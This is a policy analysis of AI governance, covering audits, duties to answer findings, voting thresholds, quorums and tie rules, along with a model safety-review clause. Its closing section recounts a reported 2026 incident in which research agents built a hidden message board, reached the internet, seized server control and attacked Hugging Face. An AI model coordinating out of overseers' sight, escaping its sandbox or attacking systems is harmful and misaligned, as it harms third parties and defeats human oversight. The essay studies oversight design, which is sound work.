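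The last possibility is a largely unredacted report to a government body, for cases such as an imminent threat to safety or a likely violation of the law. Government officials may be able to investigate or order a remedy when everyone inside the company has declined to. But developers may refuse to host evaluators who could report them, so Charnock and colleagues expect this level to be hard to establish while assessments remain voluntary.

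Charnock and colleagues recommend escalating findings in stages. A senior employee would receive every finding, the board or another oversight body would receive serious or unresolved ones, and a government body would eventually receive those the company had failed to address. The developer would publish which recommendations it accepts, a timetable for carrying them out and its reasons for rejecting the others. The company would therefore have to respond to findings, but the proposal sets no deadline for doing so. Charnock and colleagues also want individual evaluators to have whistleblower protection in case the agreed route fails.

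A stronger version would make the developer wait. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) discuss having an outsider check whether a company follows its own framework. Their lightest approach requires no delay, but in the most demanding one, a company that fails in a key area delays certain development or deployment steps until it complies. They prefer this to requiring compliance in every area, because then a trivial lapse could hold up a model.

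### The White House accord and the audit laws

President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Anthropic says it pledged to "partner with" independent auditors or evaluators, which leaves the choice of auditor to the company. The board committee would naturally receive the findings. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so nobody can compel a company to answer its auditor. It may still have had some effect, because OpenAI said its November assessments supported its commitments under the accord, ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

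Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which will require annual audits from 2028. Each large frontier developer must "retain a third party" to check whether it complies with the law's section on safety frameworks. The developer is therefore the auditor's client and will receive the findings. A duty to hold an audit does not by itself oblige the developer to answer the auditor's recommendations, although a board would find it hard to ignore a finding of non-compliance. Like the companies' own channels for reporting breaches, such an audit would miss a hazard that the framework overlooks.

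California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. A developer could choose which organisation to apply to, and once certified would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The organisation would deal with the developer directly and send the state only a general annual report. The bill did not separately require developers to reply to the organisation, but a developer that ignored its requirements could lose its certificate and the legal protection.

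AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Companies would still have chosen their own auditors and received their reports, but the bill didn't require companies to respond to the findings.

When a company chooses its own auditor, the auditor has an incentive to report favorably so that it will be hired again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that compared auditors hired by the plants with auditors assigned at random. A central fund paid the assigned auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution.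 The effect may not be the same size for AI developers, because the safety of an AI model is harder to measure than pollution and the experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once. But auditors hired by AI developers have the same incentive to report favorably.

Random assignment of reviewers would be difficult in AI for now because only a few organisations can do this work, which is why METR works with both companies. An independent body could still choose the reviewers, as Anthropic's Trust already does when it approves those for a Risk Report.

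### A duty to answer: the US nuclear weapons board

Two bodies in other fields can make recommendations that an organisation has to answer publicly by a deadline. Congress created one of them, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, in 1988. The president appoints its five members. It oversees safety at the plants and laboratories that make and maintain American nuclear weapons, which the Department of Energy runs. The board can open an investigation without the department's consent but can't order it to change anything. What it can do is start this procedure:

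1. The board sends a draft recommendation to the Secretary of Energy, who has 30 days to comment.
2. It then publishes the final version. The Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing, in whole or in part, although the board may allow up to 45 days more.
3. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board has 30 days to repeat or revise its recommendation. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision and must explain it to Congress.
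4. If the Secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to produce a plan, with a possible extension of 45 days. It then has a year to carry out the plan or tell Congress why it needs longer.

The board has issued just over 60 recommendations since 1990, and Secretaries have accepted nearly all of them at least in part. In 2019, the Secretary rejected one about a tritium plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina because the department thought its existing and planned measures were enough.

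The department has sometimes accepted a recommendation and then taken years to carry it out. In 1994 the board recommended that the department stabilise dangerous materials left over from weapons production, including plutonium solutions in ageing tanks, and wanted the most urgent work done within two to three years. The Secretary accepted, but by January 2000 the department had fallen so far behind that the board issued another recommendation on the same subject. The plan and its dates did make it easier for the board to prove that the department was late.

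In 2018 the department issued an order restricting which facilities and documents the board could see and how contractors could deal with it. The board objected, and Congress responded by amending the law to guarantee "prompt and unfettered access". OpenAI's evaluators have no similar body to turn to if the company refuses to approve a conversation.

### A duty to answer: Meta's Oversight Board

Meta must respond to the Oversight Board's recommendations within 60 days, but it can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons. The board has made more than 300 recommendations since 2021. By its own count, Meta has implemented or made progress on about three quarters of them. That figure includes unfinished work, so the share Meta has fully implemented is lower.

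Some of the recommendations changed what Meta did. In one early case, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian woman's post about breast cancer because it contained nudity. The board recommended better detection of text on such images. After Meta made the change, its systems sent about 2,500 posts to human reviewers in one month of 2023 instead of removing them automatically.

The board has had less success with recommendations that would burden Meta more. In December 2022 it made 32 recommendations about cross-check, a programme that gave celebrities, politicians and important business partners extra review before Meta removed their posts. After extending its time to respond to 90 days, Meta agreed to adopt 11 recommendations fully and 15 partly, rejected five and was still considering one. Meta can also bypass the board by making a large decision without consulting it. In January 2025 Meta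 ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for acting hastily.

### Whether the duty produces only paperwork

A company can answer every recommendation and change nothing, much as some Dissent Channel replies reportedly just restated the State Department's position. High acceptance rates don't disprove this objection, because a board could have every recommendation accepted by asking only for easy changes. The nuclear board discusses each draft with the department it is criticising, and it may drop or soften a recommendation that the Secretary would refuse.

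The breast cancer case is better evidence, because it shows that Meta changed what its systems did and didn't just promise to. The plutonium case shows the objection is partly right, since the department accepted the recommendation and then missed the dates. The two cases suggest that a duty to reply can change an organisation's behaviour, but works less well when the change is expensive. Neither case shows how much the organisation would have changed without the duty.

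The details of the duty to respond probably explain much of the difference from the Dissent Channel. The reply a diplomat receives is usually private, and nobody checks later whether it was true. The Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject the board's recommendations, not just acknowledge them. The Oversight Board also separates changes it can verify from those that Meta only says it has made. An AI developer could adopt both practices without giving an evaluator any power to stop work.

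The nuclear board's deadlines would be far too slow for the engineer, whose model would have been on sale for a month before a 45-day reply was due. Outside review can also take a while. METR published its comments on one section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on 20 October and on another on 5 November, although Anthropic may have seen them earlier. A team already inside the company could report a narrow finding much faster, and the company could answer it without waiting for a full report.

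An embedded team could also check whether the company's reply was true. After the monitoring pilot at OpenAI, the company told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The two nonprofits had not verified the fixes when they published their summary in October, ten weeks after the pilot ended.

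## Setting thresholds, deadlines, quorums and tie rules

Anyone drafting a right to demand a safety review must choose the threshold, the deadlines, the quorum, the tie rule and the majority each decision needs. These choices affect one another. For example, a low threshold achieves little if directors can prevent a decision by staying away from the meeting.

### How many people should have to agree

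To see what a threshold does, suppose a company has twelve safety reviewers, each of whom can support or reject a colleague's demand for a review. Each reviewer supports the demand with probability 0.6 if the hazard is real and 0.1 if it is a false alarm. In either case, the reviewers vote independently of one another. These probabilities are only illustrative.

If each of *n* reviewers supports the demand with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them support it is:

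$$P(\text{at least } k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i}\,(1-p)^{n-i}$$

Each term is the chance of exactly *i* supporters. For example, there are 495 ways to choose four people from twelve, so the chance of exactly four supporters in a real case is 495 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4⁸, or 4.2%. Adding the chances of five through twelve supporters brings the chance of at least four to 98.5%.

| Supporters needed, out of 12 | Review of a real hazard (*p* = 0.6) | Review of a real hazard when staff are afraid (*p* = 0.3) | Review of a false alarm (*p* = 0.1) |
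|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 99.9% | 91% | 34% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 75% | 11% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 51% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 94% | 28% | 0.4% |
| 7 | 66.5% | 4% | under 0.01% |

A threshold of four catches nearly every real hazard and triggers a review for about one false alarm in 39. A threshold of seven, a majority, would almost eliminate unnecessary reviews but miss a third of the real hazards. Four is the better threshold unless an unnecessary review does far more harm than a missed hazard.

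Suppose staff raise 100 concerns a year and ten are real. If reviewers fear for their careers and the chance that each one supports reviewing a real hazard falls to 0.3, a threshold of four would lead the company to review only about five of the ten, along with two false alarms. Lowering the threshold to two would catch nine, but the company would also review 31 false alarms. Protecting the reviewers would avoid most of those unnecessary reviews. If they weren't afraid, a threshold of four would catch almost all ten real hazards with only two false alarms.

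The calculation assumes that all twelve have seen the evidence. The engineer in the example should be able to start the process alone, and the company should then have to send her logs to the reviewers.

A rule that lets four people out of twelve force a review is similar to rules in legislatures and courts, though it may seem undemocratic. Vermeule (2005), in *Submajority Rules*, notes that four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can put a case on the court's agenda, and that a fifth of the members present in either house of Congress can force a roll-call vote. He argues that such rules let a minority make the majority account for itself in public.

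The obvious weakness of these rules is that the majority can reverse the minority's decision. Vermeule suggests protecting that decision with other rules or customs, or using these rules only for steps that are hard to reverse, such as releasing information. A safety review fits the second suggestion well, because a later vote can't undo what the directors have learned from it. An order to stop work needs more protection, because a majority could lift it the same day.

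### When reviewers influence one another

Real reviewers don't decide independently. A secret ballot prevents them from copying one another's votes, but the same evidence can still mislead all of them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. So if one reviewer is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Suppose we change the example so that, in one of every five cases with a real hazard, the reviewers see only a management summary that leaves out the missing logs, and each supports a review with probability 0.1. In the other four, they see the logs, and the probability is 0.725. Average support is still 0.6, but a threshold of four now catches only 80% of real hazards instead of 98.5%, because nearly all the reviewers miss the problem when they see only the summary. Doubling both the number of reviewers and the threshold wouldn't help.

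*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) found a similar problem in panels of AI models. Six language models judged whether items such as prompts and conversations were safe, and the panel flagged an item if at least four of them called it unsafe. Working alone, the models wrongly flagged 36.4% of harmless items on average. If their errors had been independent, combining their votes would have cut the rate to 8.6%. The panel's actual rate was 21.6%, because the models tended to make mistakes on the same items.

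Group pressure did more damage. Hu and Qu had the models judge each item again after reading a message in which six invented colleagues all gave the wrong answer. The panel then wrongly flagged every harmless item, compared with 43% when the invented colleagues abstained. The message had raised the average model's error rate on harmless items to 87.5%, and majority voting can't correct an error that most members make. The formula still worked when it used the models' new error rates.

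The models followed pushes towards "unsafe" about 75% of the time but pushes towards "safe" only 17% of the time. Employees may behave differently, and at a company about to launch a product, the pressure would probably be towards "safe". The experiment is still a good reason to collect votes before any discussion. In a related test on four of the models, they abandoned correct "safe" verdicts about 12 percentage points more often when a single colleague gave the wrong answer.

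The drafter can reduce both problems by requiring that each reviewer get the original records as well as any summary, that reviewers vote privately without seeing a running total, and that the twelve come from teams with different managers. A petition is worse in almost every way, because the first person to sign is exposed and everyone after her can see who has and hasn't signed.

### Three deadlines and an honest clock

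If the rules set only one deadline, for a "response", a company can meet it by just acknowledging the concern. Drafters should set separate deadlines for the acknowledgement, an interim answer and a decision.

The acknowledgement, which mainly establishes the date the company received the concern, can be due the next business day. An interim answer a week later should state which facts management accepts, which tests are under way and whether the launch date still stands. The engineer can then correct any misunderstanding before anyone decides. The decision should name the person or body that made it, give reasons and set dates for any changes. Ten business days is a reasonable limit for a decision on a planned release, though a drafter might allow longer for a hazard that isn't urgent.

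The company may also dispute when the clock started. Under both OpenAI's agreement with California and the EU's procedure for qualified alerts, the clock starts only when the file is complete. Suppose a clause gives management ten business days from a complete file, and each request for more information restarts the count. If management asks a question on the ninth day three times in a row, and gets an immediate answer each time, the decision isn't due until 37 business days after the engineer filed, or more than seven weeks.

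To prevent this, the clause should list the required documents and give the recipient one business day, and only one chance, to name anything missing. A valid objection should pause the clock instead of restarting it, so a question on the ninth day that took a day to answer would delay the decision by one day. The clause should also set a final date that no request can move.

A strict deadline could also hurt the engineer, because the company usually holds the logs and management might withhold a record until the reviewers had to report without it. The remedy is to extend the hold on the release by one day for each day that management is late in handing over records, so that stalling the review also delays the release.

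### How many must attend

A quorum prevents a handful of members from deciding for everyone, but it also lets members block a vote by staying away. Under Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board's quorum is a majority of its seats unless the company's documents set a different number. A majority of the directors present then decides. On a nine-seat board, five directors make a quorum, and if only five attend, three can decide. If five stay away, the other four can't hold a valid vote.

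Empty seats make this worse, because they count towards the total. In *Applied Energetics v. Farley*, the only director left on a three-seat board had issued himself 25 million shares and set himself a salary of $150,000. The Delaware courts ruled that he had no authority to do either, because one director out of three was not a quorum. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Mecleary v. John S. Mecleary, Inc* (1923), four directors of a nine-seat board couldn't elect anyone to fill a vacancy.

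Directors who resign in protest could therefore leave their allies unable to act. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, an equipment maker, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-armed drones without consulting them first (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*). If a quorum had required a majority of the board's seats, the two remaining members couldn't have voted on anything.

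Bylaws can lower a Delaware board's quorum to as little as a third of its seats. On a nine-seat board, three directors could then hold a meeting, and two of them could decide a vote. This is a poor rule for votes on an important release, because whoever schedules the meeting could pick a day when most opponents are away.

It is better to let directors attend remotely. Delaware law already counts remote directors as present if everyone in the meeting can hear one another, unless the company's documents forbid it. The board can also name alternates in advance to replace absent committee members. Alternates need access to the evidence before the meeting, or they will probably defer to whoever briefs them.

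A committee can keep working through vacancies more easily than a full board because its default quorum is a majority of its serving members, not of all its seats. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has five members and follows this default, three make a quorum and two of those three can decide. The two members who don't sit on the for-profit company's board could then outvote a third member if the other two were absent.

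A drafter could also treat a missing quorum as a refusal to release the model. Supporters of the launch would then have no reason to stay away, but opponents would have one. Holding a second meeting on the next business day, with a lower quorum, deals with boycotts by either side. That meeting should be limited to the same motion so that the smaller group can't decide something else.

An abstention can block a motion as effectively as an absence. If six directors of a Delaware corporation attend and vote three to two with one abstention, the motion fails, because three is not a majority of the six present. A director who must abstain because of a conflict of interest should therefore leave the meeting for that vote, provided enough others remain for a quorum.

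### What happens after a tie

If six directors split three to three on a motion to release the model, the motion fails and the model stays unreleased. If they split the same way on a motion to halt the release, that motion also fails and the model ships. Whoever writes the agenda therefore decides the outcome of a tie, so the clause should fix the wording of the motion in advance.

A tie had this effect at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an American regulator, in September 2021. Utilities can change their rates by giving FERC 60 days' notice, and a change normally takes effect if the commission doesn't act in time. The commissioners split two to two over a pricing rule from PJM, a regional power grid operator, and the rule took effect without majority approval, as FERC recorded in a notice.

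In 2016, federal judges held that they couldn't review an earlier tie because the commission hadn't issued an order. Congress changed the law in 2018, so a tie that lets a rate change take effect now counts as an order accepting it, and each commissioner must explain his or her view in writing. In *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), the first case under the new law, the Third Circuit had those explanations before it and upheld the rule.

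The rule requiring written reasons after a tie is worth copying, because it makes each director answerable for the result. Court review is less useful for a model release. The judgment came more than two years after PJM's rule took effect, and under the Federal Power Act an appeal doesn't suspend a rule unless someone orders it. A developer could release several generations of models in that time.

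Drafters have several ways to break a tie or limit its effects. The simplest is to have an odd number of members, but one vacancy, absence or conflict of interest leaves an even number of voters. The energy commission has five seats but tied because only four commissioners were sitting.

A casting vote lets the chair break a tie immediately by voting again. It works well if the chair is independent but badly if she is the chief executive's closest ally. Delaware lets a company give a director extra votes, but only in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document that outranks its bylaws. The certificate should limit the second vote to ties. If the chair has two votes on everything and five directors attend, she and one ally can tie with the other three.

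An outside tie-breaker, such as an evaluator both sides accept, avoids giving the chair so much power. The company has to choose this person before any dispute and keep her informed about its models, because she couldn't learn enough in two days. It should also establish her role in its certificate of incorporation, since Delaware law otherwise leaves a company's management to its directors. An evaluator who depends on the company for future work may hesitate to vote to stop a launch.

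Automatic escalation sends a tied question to another body without anyone having to ask. For example, a committee's tie might go to the full board. Escalation is useful when the second body is more independent or better informed, but mostly adds delay when both bodies have the same members. The second body can also tie, so the last body in the chain needs a default rule.

One way to handle a tied vote is to wait and then leave things as they are. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project on how to report AI test results, does this in its own governance. A tie defers a proposal for 30 days so that the steering group can consider new evidence, and if the tie persists, "the status quo prevails". That rule is clear enough when the proposal is to change a document. When a model has a launch date, though, management could argue that the status quo is the schedule, while whoever raised the concern could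 argue that it is the unreleased model. A safety clause therefore has to specify whether the launch goes ahead or is held after a tie.

An expiring hold keeps the model back for a fixed period after a tie and then allows the release unless a majority extends the hold. This stops half of a board from blocking a product forever, but management may be tempted to wait until the hold runs out. Extending the hold when records arrive late makes waiting less attractive. An expiring hold is unsuitable if the company plans to publish the model's weights, because it couldn't take them back.

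### Why a court is a poor tie-breaker

Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint a custodian, an outsider who can manage a deadlocked company. Under Delaware Code's *§ 226. Appointment of custodian or receiver of corporation on deadlock* (2021), any shareholder can ask for one if the directors are too divided to reach the required vote, the shareholders can't end the division, and the business is suffering or faces irreparable injury. The law firm Morris James describes one case, *Kleinberg v. Aharon*, in which a six-member board had split evenly over a deal, the chief executive's future and several lawsuits.

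A custodian's powers can be limited to something close to what a tied board needs. FindLaw's *Del. Ct. May Appoint Custodian When Shareholder Deadlock Bars Election of Quorum* reports that the court in *Bentas v. Haseotes* (2000) told the custodian to vote only when the directors were evenly divided or absences threatened the quorum, and then only on disputes he considered significant.

But the court usually acts too slowly for a launch dispute. When the two owners of the translation company TransPerfect fell out, one of them, Elizabeth Elting, asked for a temporary custodian until the trial. She had to show that the company urgently needed one for its protection, and the court refused her request (*Chancery refuses to appoint temporary custodian for deadlocked company*, 2014). After a six-day trial, the court decided in August 2015 to appoint a custodian to sell the company, and the other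 owner appealed.

The legal test is injury to the business, which also favours a release. A shareholder could argue that a long hold is ruining the company, but a danger to the public wouldn't count unless it also threatened the business. A custodian's normal job is to keep the business going. A director who owns no shares can't apply.

### Larger majorities for steps that can't be undone

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a procedure for pausing a government AGI project, and also suggests that the project's board require larger majorities for riskier decisions. The board could use a simple majority to approve reversible, lower-risk decisions, such as adopting new testing methods or changing reporting rules. It would need a supermajority for consequential decisions that might be irreversible, such as letting staff use a newly trained model or resuming training after a pause.

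She also wants a supermajority each time the technical team presents a safety case at one of her checkpoints, but doesn't specify its size. If it were two thirds on a board of nine, six members would have to approve each step and four could block it. On a five-member board like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which she recommends as a model for choosing members, four would have to approve and two could block. A drafter should work out these numbers before choosing a fraction, because the fraction alone doesn't show how few members can block a step.

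The supermajority requirement must apply to the decision to go ahead with a release. If the board instead needed a two-thirds vote to halt a release, four of nine directors could keep an unsafe model on schedule.

Schuett and colleagues warn that a very high majority or quorum could bias an ethics board towards inaction. Inaction keeps a model back if the board must approve each release, but lets the launch go ahead if the board can only object. The warning is therefore most serious for advisory boards, which can't influence a company unless they agree on something.

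Schuett and colleagues set out many other choices for an AI ethics board, often comparing them with the rules of Meta's Oversight Board. On a ten-member board, a majority of all members is six votes, but a majority of those present is only four if seven attend. Meta's board counts those present and bans proxy votes, in which someone else votes for an absent member. A ban is sensible when the vote depends on technical evidence that the absent member hasn't heard discussed.

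They also advise that a board should be able to meet at short notice without waiting for the company to ask. Meta's board normally needs eight weeks' notice for a meeting in person but only two days for one held remotely, with an exception for imminent emergencies. In the example, the board could vote before the engineer's model launches if it needed two days' notice, but eight weeks would be too long.

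If an ethics board's decisions bind the company, its contract should state whether the directors can override them. Schuett and colleagues suggest allowing this by at least as large a majority as the ethics board's. For example, if eight of twelve members voted to hold a model, at least six of nine directors would have to vote to release it. Schuett and colleagues also think that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and that nobody should lose a seat over the substance of a decision. Without these limits, management's allies could respond to a tie by removing a member who opposed them.

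### Stopping a minority from obstructing

A determined minority could use these rules to wear a company down. Four reviewers might file repeated demands about a product they dislike, or invent a new worry each time a hold was about to expire. With twelve reviewers and a threshold of four, three groups could take turns doing this.

The developer should limit repeat demands about the same hazard unless someone has significant new evidence, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. The reviewers should judge whether the evidence is new, because management could otherwise reject almost anything as a repeat. Limiting each person to one demand wouldn't prevent repeats, since each group would use its own, and it would stop a reviewer from raising a second, unrelated hazard.

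The drafter should also cap the total time that demands can delay one release. After that, people could still force a review, but only a majority of the board could delay the release further. The cap answers the objection about obstruction, which is mostly about delay, and preserves the right to have a hazard examined.

Punishing people whose concerns prove wrong would be a mistake, because it would make reviewers hesitate to report real hazards as well as imaginary ones. In the model above, fear cuts detection from 98.5% to 51%, while a threshold of four already screens out 97% of false alarms. The company can still use its ordinary rules to discipline someone who knowingly fabricates evidence.

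Under these limits, a minority that is right but can't persuade the board will eventually lose, and the developer will release the model. A right to demand a review gives dissenters time and evidence, but not a permanent veto. A drafter who wants to give them one should say so openly and expect much stronger opposition.

### A model clause

The clause below is for a company with twelve safety reviewers, a board of nine and a safety committee of seven directors. The exact numbers matter less than having a rule for each situation.

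1. Any employee or contracted tester may send the board's secretary a written safety concern about a model. By the end of the next business day, the secretary must acknowledge it and send it to the twelve reviewers with the records on an agreed list.
2. Each reviewer has two more business days to tell the secretary privately whether the company should carry out a safety review. If at least four say yes, the company must do so. Day 1 is the following business day.
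3. The company may not release the model or widen access to it while the reviewers vote or, if they demand a review, until the hold ends under this clause.
4. Three people who did not help prepare the release must carry out the review. They must give interim findings by day 5 and a written report by day 8 to management, every director and the person who raised the concern.
5. Management must supply any record on the list within one business day of a request. A missing record does not stop the clock, but each business day of delay adds one day to the limits in paragraphs 8 and 9.
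6. After receiving the report, and by day 10, the safety committee must vote on the motion "The company may release the model". A majority of its serving members is a quorum, and members may attend remotely. If too few attend, the committee must meet on the next business day, when one third is enough.
7. If the motion passes, the hold ends. If a majority votes against it, the company may not release the model until the committee approves a later motion. If the committee ties or reaches no valid decision, the full board must vote on the same motion within three business days, and each director must give written reasons.
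8. If the board also ties or reaches no valid decision, the hold ends after day 20. If the company could not undo the release, for example because it would publish the model's weights, the hold ends only when two thirds of all directors approve.
9. A further demand about the same hazard needs new evidence, and the reviewers decide whether it is new. Without a majority decision against a release that the company could undo, demands may hold it for no more than 20 business days in total. Votes under paragraph 2 may add no more than three.
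10. The secretary must keep names and individual reviewers' votes confidential, and the company may not punish anyone for using this clause in good faith. A change to the clause does not apply to a concern that someone has already filed.

Paragraph 6 protects the minority from immediate reversal because the directors, who keep the final decision, can't make it until they have the report. Paragraph 3 covers a concern raised the day before a launch, when the reviewers would otherwise have no time to vote. It lets a single employee delay a launch for three business days, and paragraph 9 prevents her colleagues from delaying it again in the same way.

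The company should put the clause somewhere harder to change than its safety framework, such as a contract with an outside body that can enforce it. Paragraph 10 stops managers from rewriting the rules during a dispute but not from abolishing them afterwards.

### One dispute, day by day

Suppose the engineer finds on Monday 5 April 2027 that the model switches off its logs. The launch is two weeks away.

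| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 5 April | The engineer files her concern. |
| Tuesday 6 April | The secretary acknowledges it and sends her test records to the twelve reviewers. |
| Thursday 8 April | Five reviewers say yes, so the company must carry out a review. |
| Friday 9 April, day 1 | The review team asks for the model's logging settings, which are on the agreed list. |
| Wednesday 14 April, day 4 | Management supplies them two business days late. The limit on the hold moves from day 20 to day 22. |
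| Thursday 15 April, day 5 | The team reports that the model switched off its logs in three of 40 test runs. |
| Monday 19 April, day 7 | The launch date passes with the model still on hold. |
| Tuesday 20 April, day 8 | The team recommends moving the logs to a system that the model can't reach. |
| Thursday 22 April, day 10 | One committee member has a conflict of interest and leaves. The other six split three to three. |
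| Monday 26 April, day 12 | Management has moved the logs, and the team repeats the test 100 times without a failure. |
| Tuesday 27 April, day 13 | Seven of the nine directors attend the board meeting and vote five to two for release. |
| Wednesday 28 April | The company launches the model, nine days late. |

The committee tied on 22 April. If it had been voting on a motion to halt the release, that tie would have let the company launch the next morning, before anyone had fixed the logs. Under the clause as written, if the board had also tied, the hold would have lasted until the end of Monday 10 May.

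A false alarm would have caused a much shorter delay. If the team hadn't been able to reproduce the engineer's result, the committee could have approved the release as soon as it received the report on 20 April, one day after the planned launch.

The board's vote would also have had a different result if the company had planned to publish the model's weights. Lifting the hold would then have required two thirds of the nine directors, or six votes. Only five voted in favour, so the model would have stayed on hold.

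## Testing the rights against two OpenAI incidents

The engineer in the example saw the danger and filed her concern the same day. In two real incidents at OpenAI in 2026, staff either noticed part of the problem without grasping its importance or didn't notice it for weeks. These incidents are harder tests of a right to demand a review, because nobody can use that right without knowing enough about the problem.

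### What staff knew before the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach began on a research network where OpenAI trains and tests AI agents. OpenAI meant most of these agents to work alone, many of them without internet access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes what the agents did instead and how staff responded.

On 12 May an agent left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a file it needed. Others found the note and added their own, and the server became an unauthorised message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, partly by using tips from the board. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which team it was, whom it told or what it recommended.

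On Saturday 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required".

Late on 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. Responders opened a security incident the next day, discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server, and took it offline. They fixed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the server, which wiped the message board. The leaders overseeing the response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

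Agents were back on the internet within about a day and soon had a new message board. About 1,200 of them used it, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The attacking agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

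Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and on 20 July it connected them to the attack, which had ended a week earlier.

So the company's responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but eight days later the leaders dealing with the crash apparently didn't. That information might have changed the decision to restart.

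### Which rights could have acted in time

The table tests four rights at each date: a staff demand under the model clause, a stop right like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, an inquiry by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and a qualified alert from the EU's scientific panel.

| Date | Staff demand | Stop right | SSC inquiry | EU alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees the board | In time | In time, if the halt lasted | In time, if someone told the committee | No, outsiders didn't know |
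| 27 June: the test continues | Interim findings in time, full report too late | In time, if the halt lasted | In time, if it met within two weeks | No |
| 5–7 July: crash and restart | Too late | In time, as a hold on the restart | Only with an urgent meeting | No |
| 11–13 July: the attack | Too late | No, OpenAI didn't know about the attack | Too late | No |
| 16–20 July: disclosure and discovery | Too late | Too late for Hugging Face, but not for OpenAI's own systems | Too late | Too late |

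If a member of the team that saw the board had filed a concern on Friday 29 May and four of the twelve reviewers had agreed, the model clause would have required a written report by 15 June, nearly four weeks before the attack. Among other things, the review team could have found that on 26 May agents in an unrelated run had used Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online.

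A demand on 27 June would have produced interim findings on 9 July, allowing for the Independence Day holiday, and a full report on 14 July, the day after the attack ended. If the demand had come on 5 July, even the interim findings wouldn't have been due until 15 July.

The incident also exposes a gap in the model clause, which holds back only a release or wider access during a review. An internal research model led the attack, and OpenAI never planned to release it, so the clause would have allowed the tests to continue throughout the review. A drafter should extend the hold to any training or test that the concern is about.

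A stop right would have been quicker. An hour's halt on 27 June would have achieved little by itself, but under Hastings-Woodhouse's procedure two more teams would have received a written report, and someone on them might have heard about the events of late May.

The best opportunity came after the crash, because by 5 July the tests were already down and somebody had to decide to restart them. Keeping them off for another week would have been less disruptive than stopping a running test, as somebody would have had to do on 27 June. If a restart had required approval from an official outside the testing team who had seen every earlier alert about the same test, OpenAI would have had a good chance of connecting the message board with the crash.

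Even so, a longer pause might only have postponed the attack. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents found another within about a day. Reviewers would have had to ask why agents that were supposed to work alone kept cooperating, and whether the next test should run before OpenAI knew the answer.

By 16 July it was too late to protect Hugging Face, but the agents had also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July they gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. They read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An employee who knew about the message board and read Hugging Face's announcement might have stopped the tests three days earlier.

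Regulators couldn't have helped in time. Even if the scientific panel had sent a complete alert on 27 June, the EU's AI Office would have had until 11 July, the day the attack began, to decide what to do, and its enforcement powers didn't start until 2 August. If the activity that responders found on 27 June had counted as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, during the attack.

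### Whether anyone would have used the rights

The right moment to object is easy to find once the outcome is known. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted to stop the test and lost the argument. The on-call staff considered stopping it but thought that was unnecessary. They may well have reasoned that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alert about hacking meant the test was working.

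Their colleagues might have agreed that the concern was a false alarm. If the twelve reviewers had thought so, it would almost certainly have received fewer than four votes. Lower voting thresholds and protection from retaliation do little when people misjudge what they are seeing.

But even a failed demand would have left a written record with the board's secretary and the twelve reviewers. One of them could have mentioned the message board when the server crashed. This is a reason to let people file a concern with little effort, before they are sure it is serious.

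A company can also make certain events start a review automatically. If a review had been required whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, the team that saw this happen in late May wouldn't have had to recognise its importance or persuade anybody to start one.

It is unclear how many people knew enough to object. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR doesn't report when the researchers learned this. They may have learned it only from the investigation, but if they knew before July, more people knew of the warning signs than OpenAI's account suggests.

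### What the Safety and Security Committee knew

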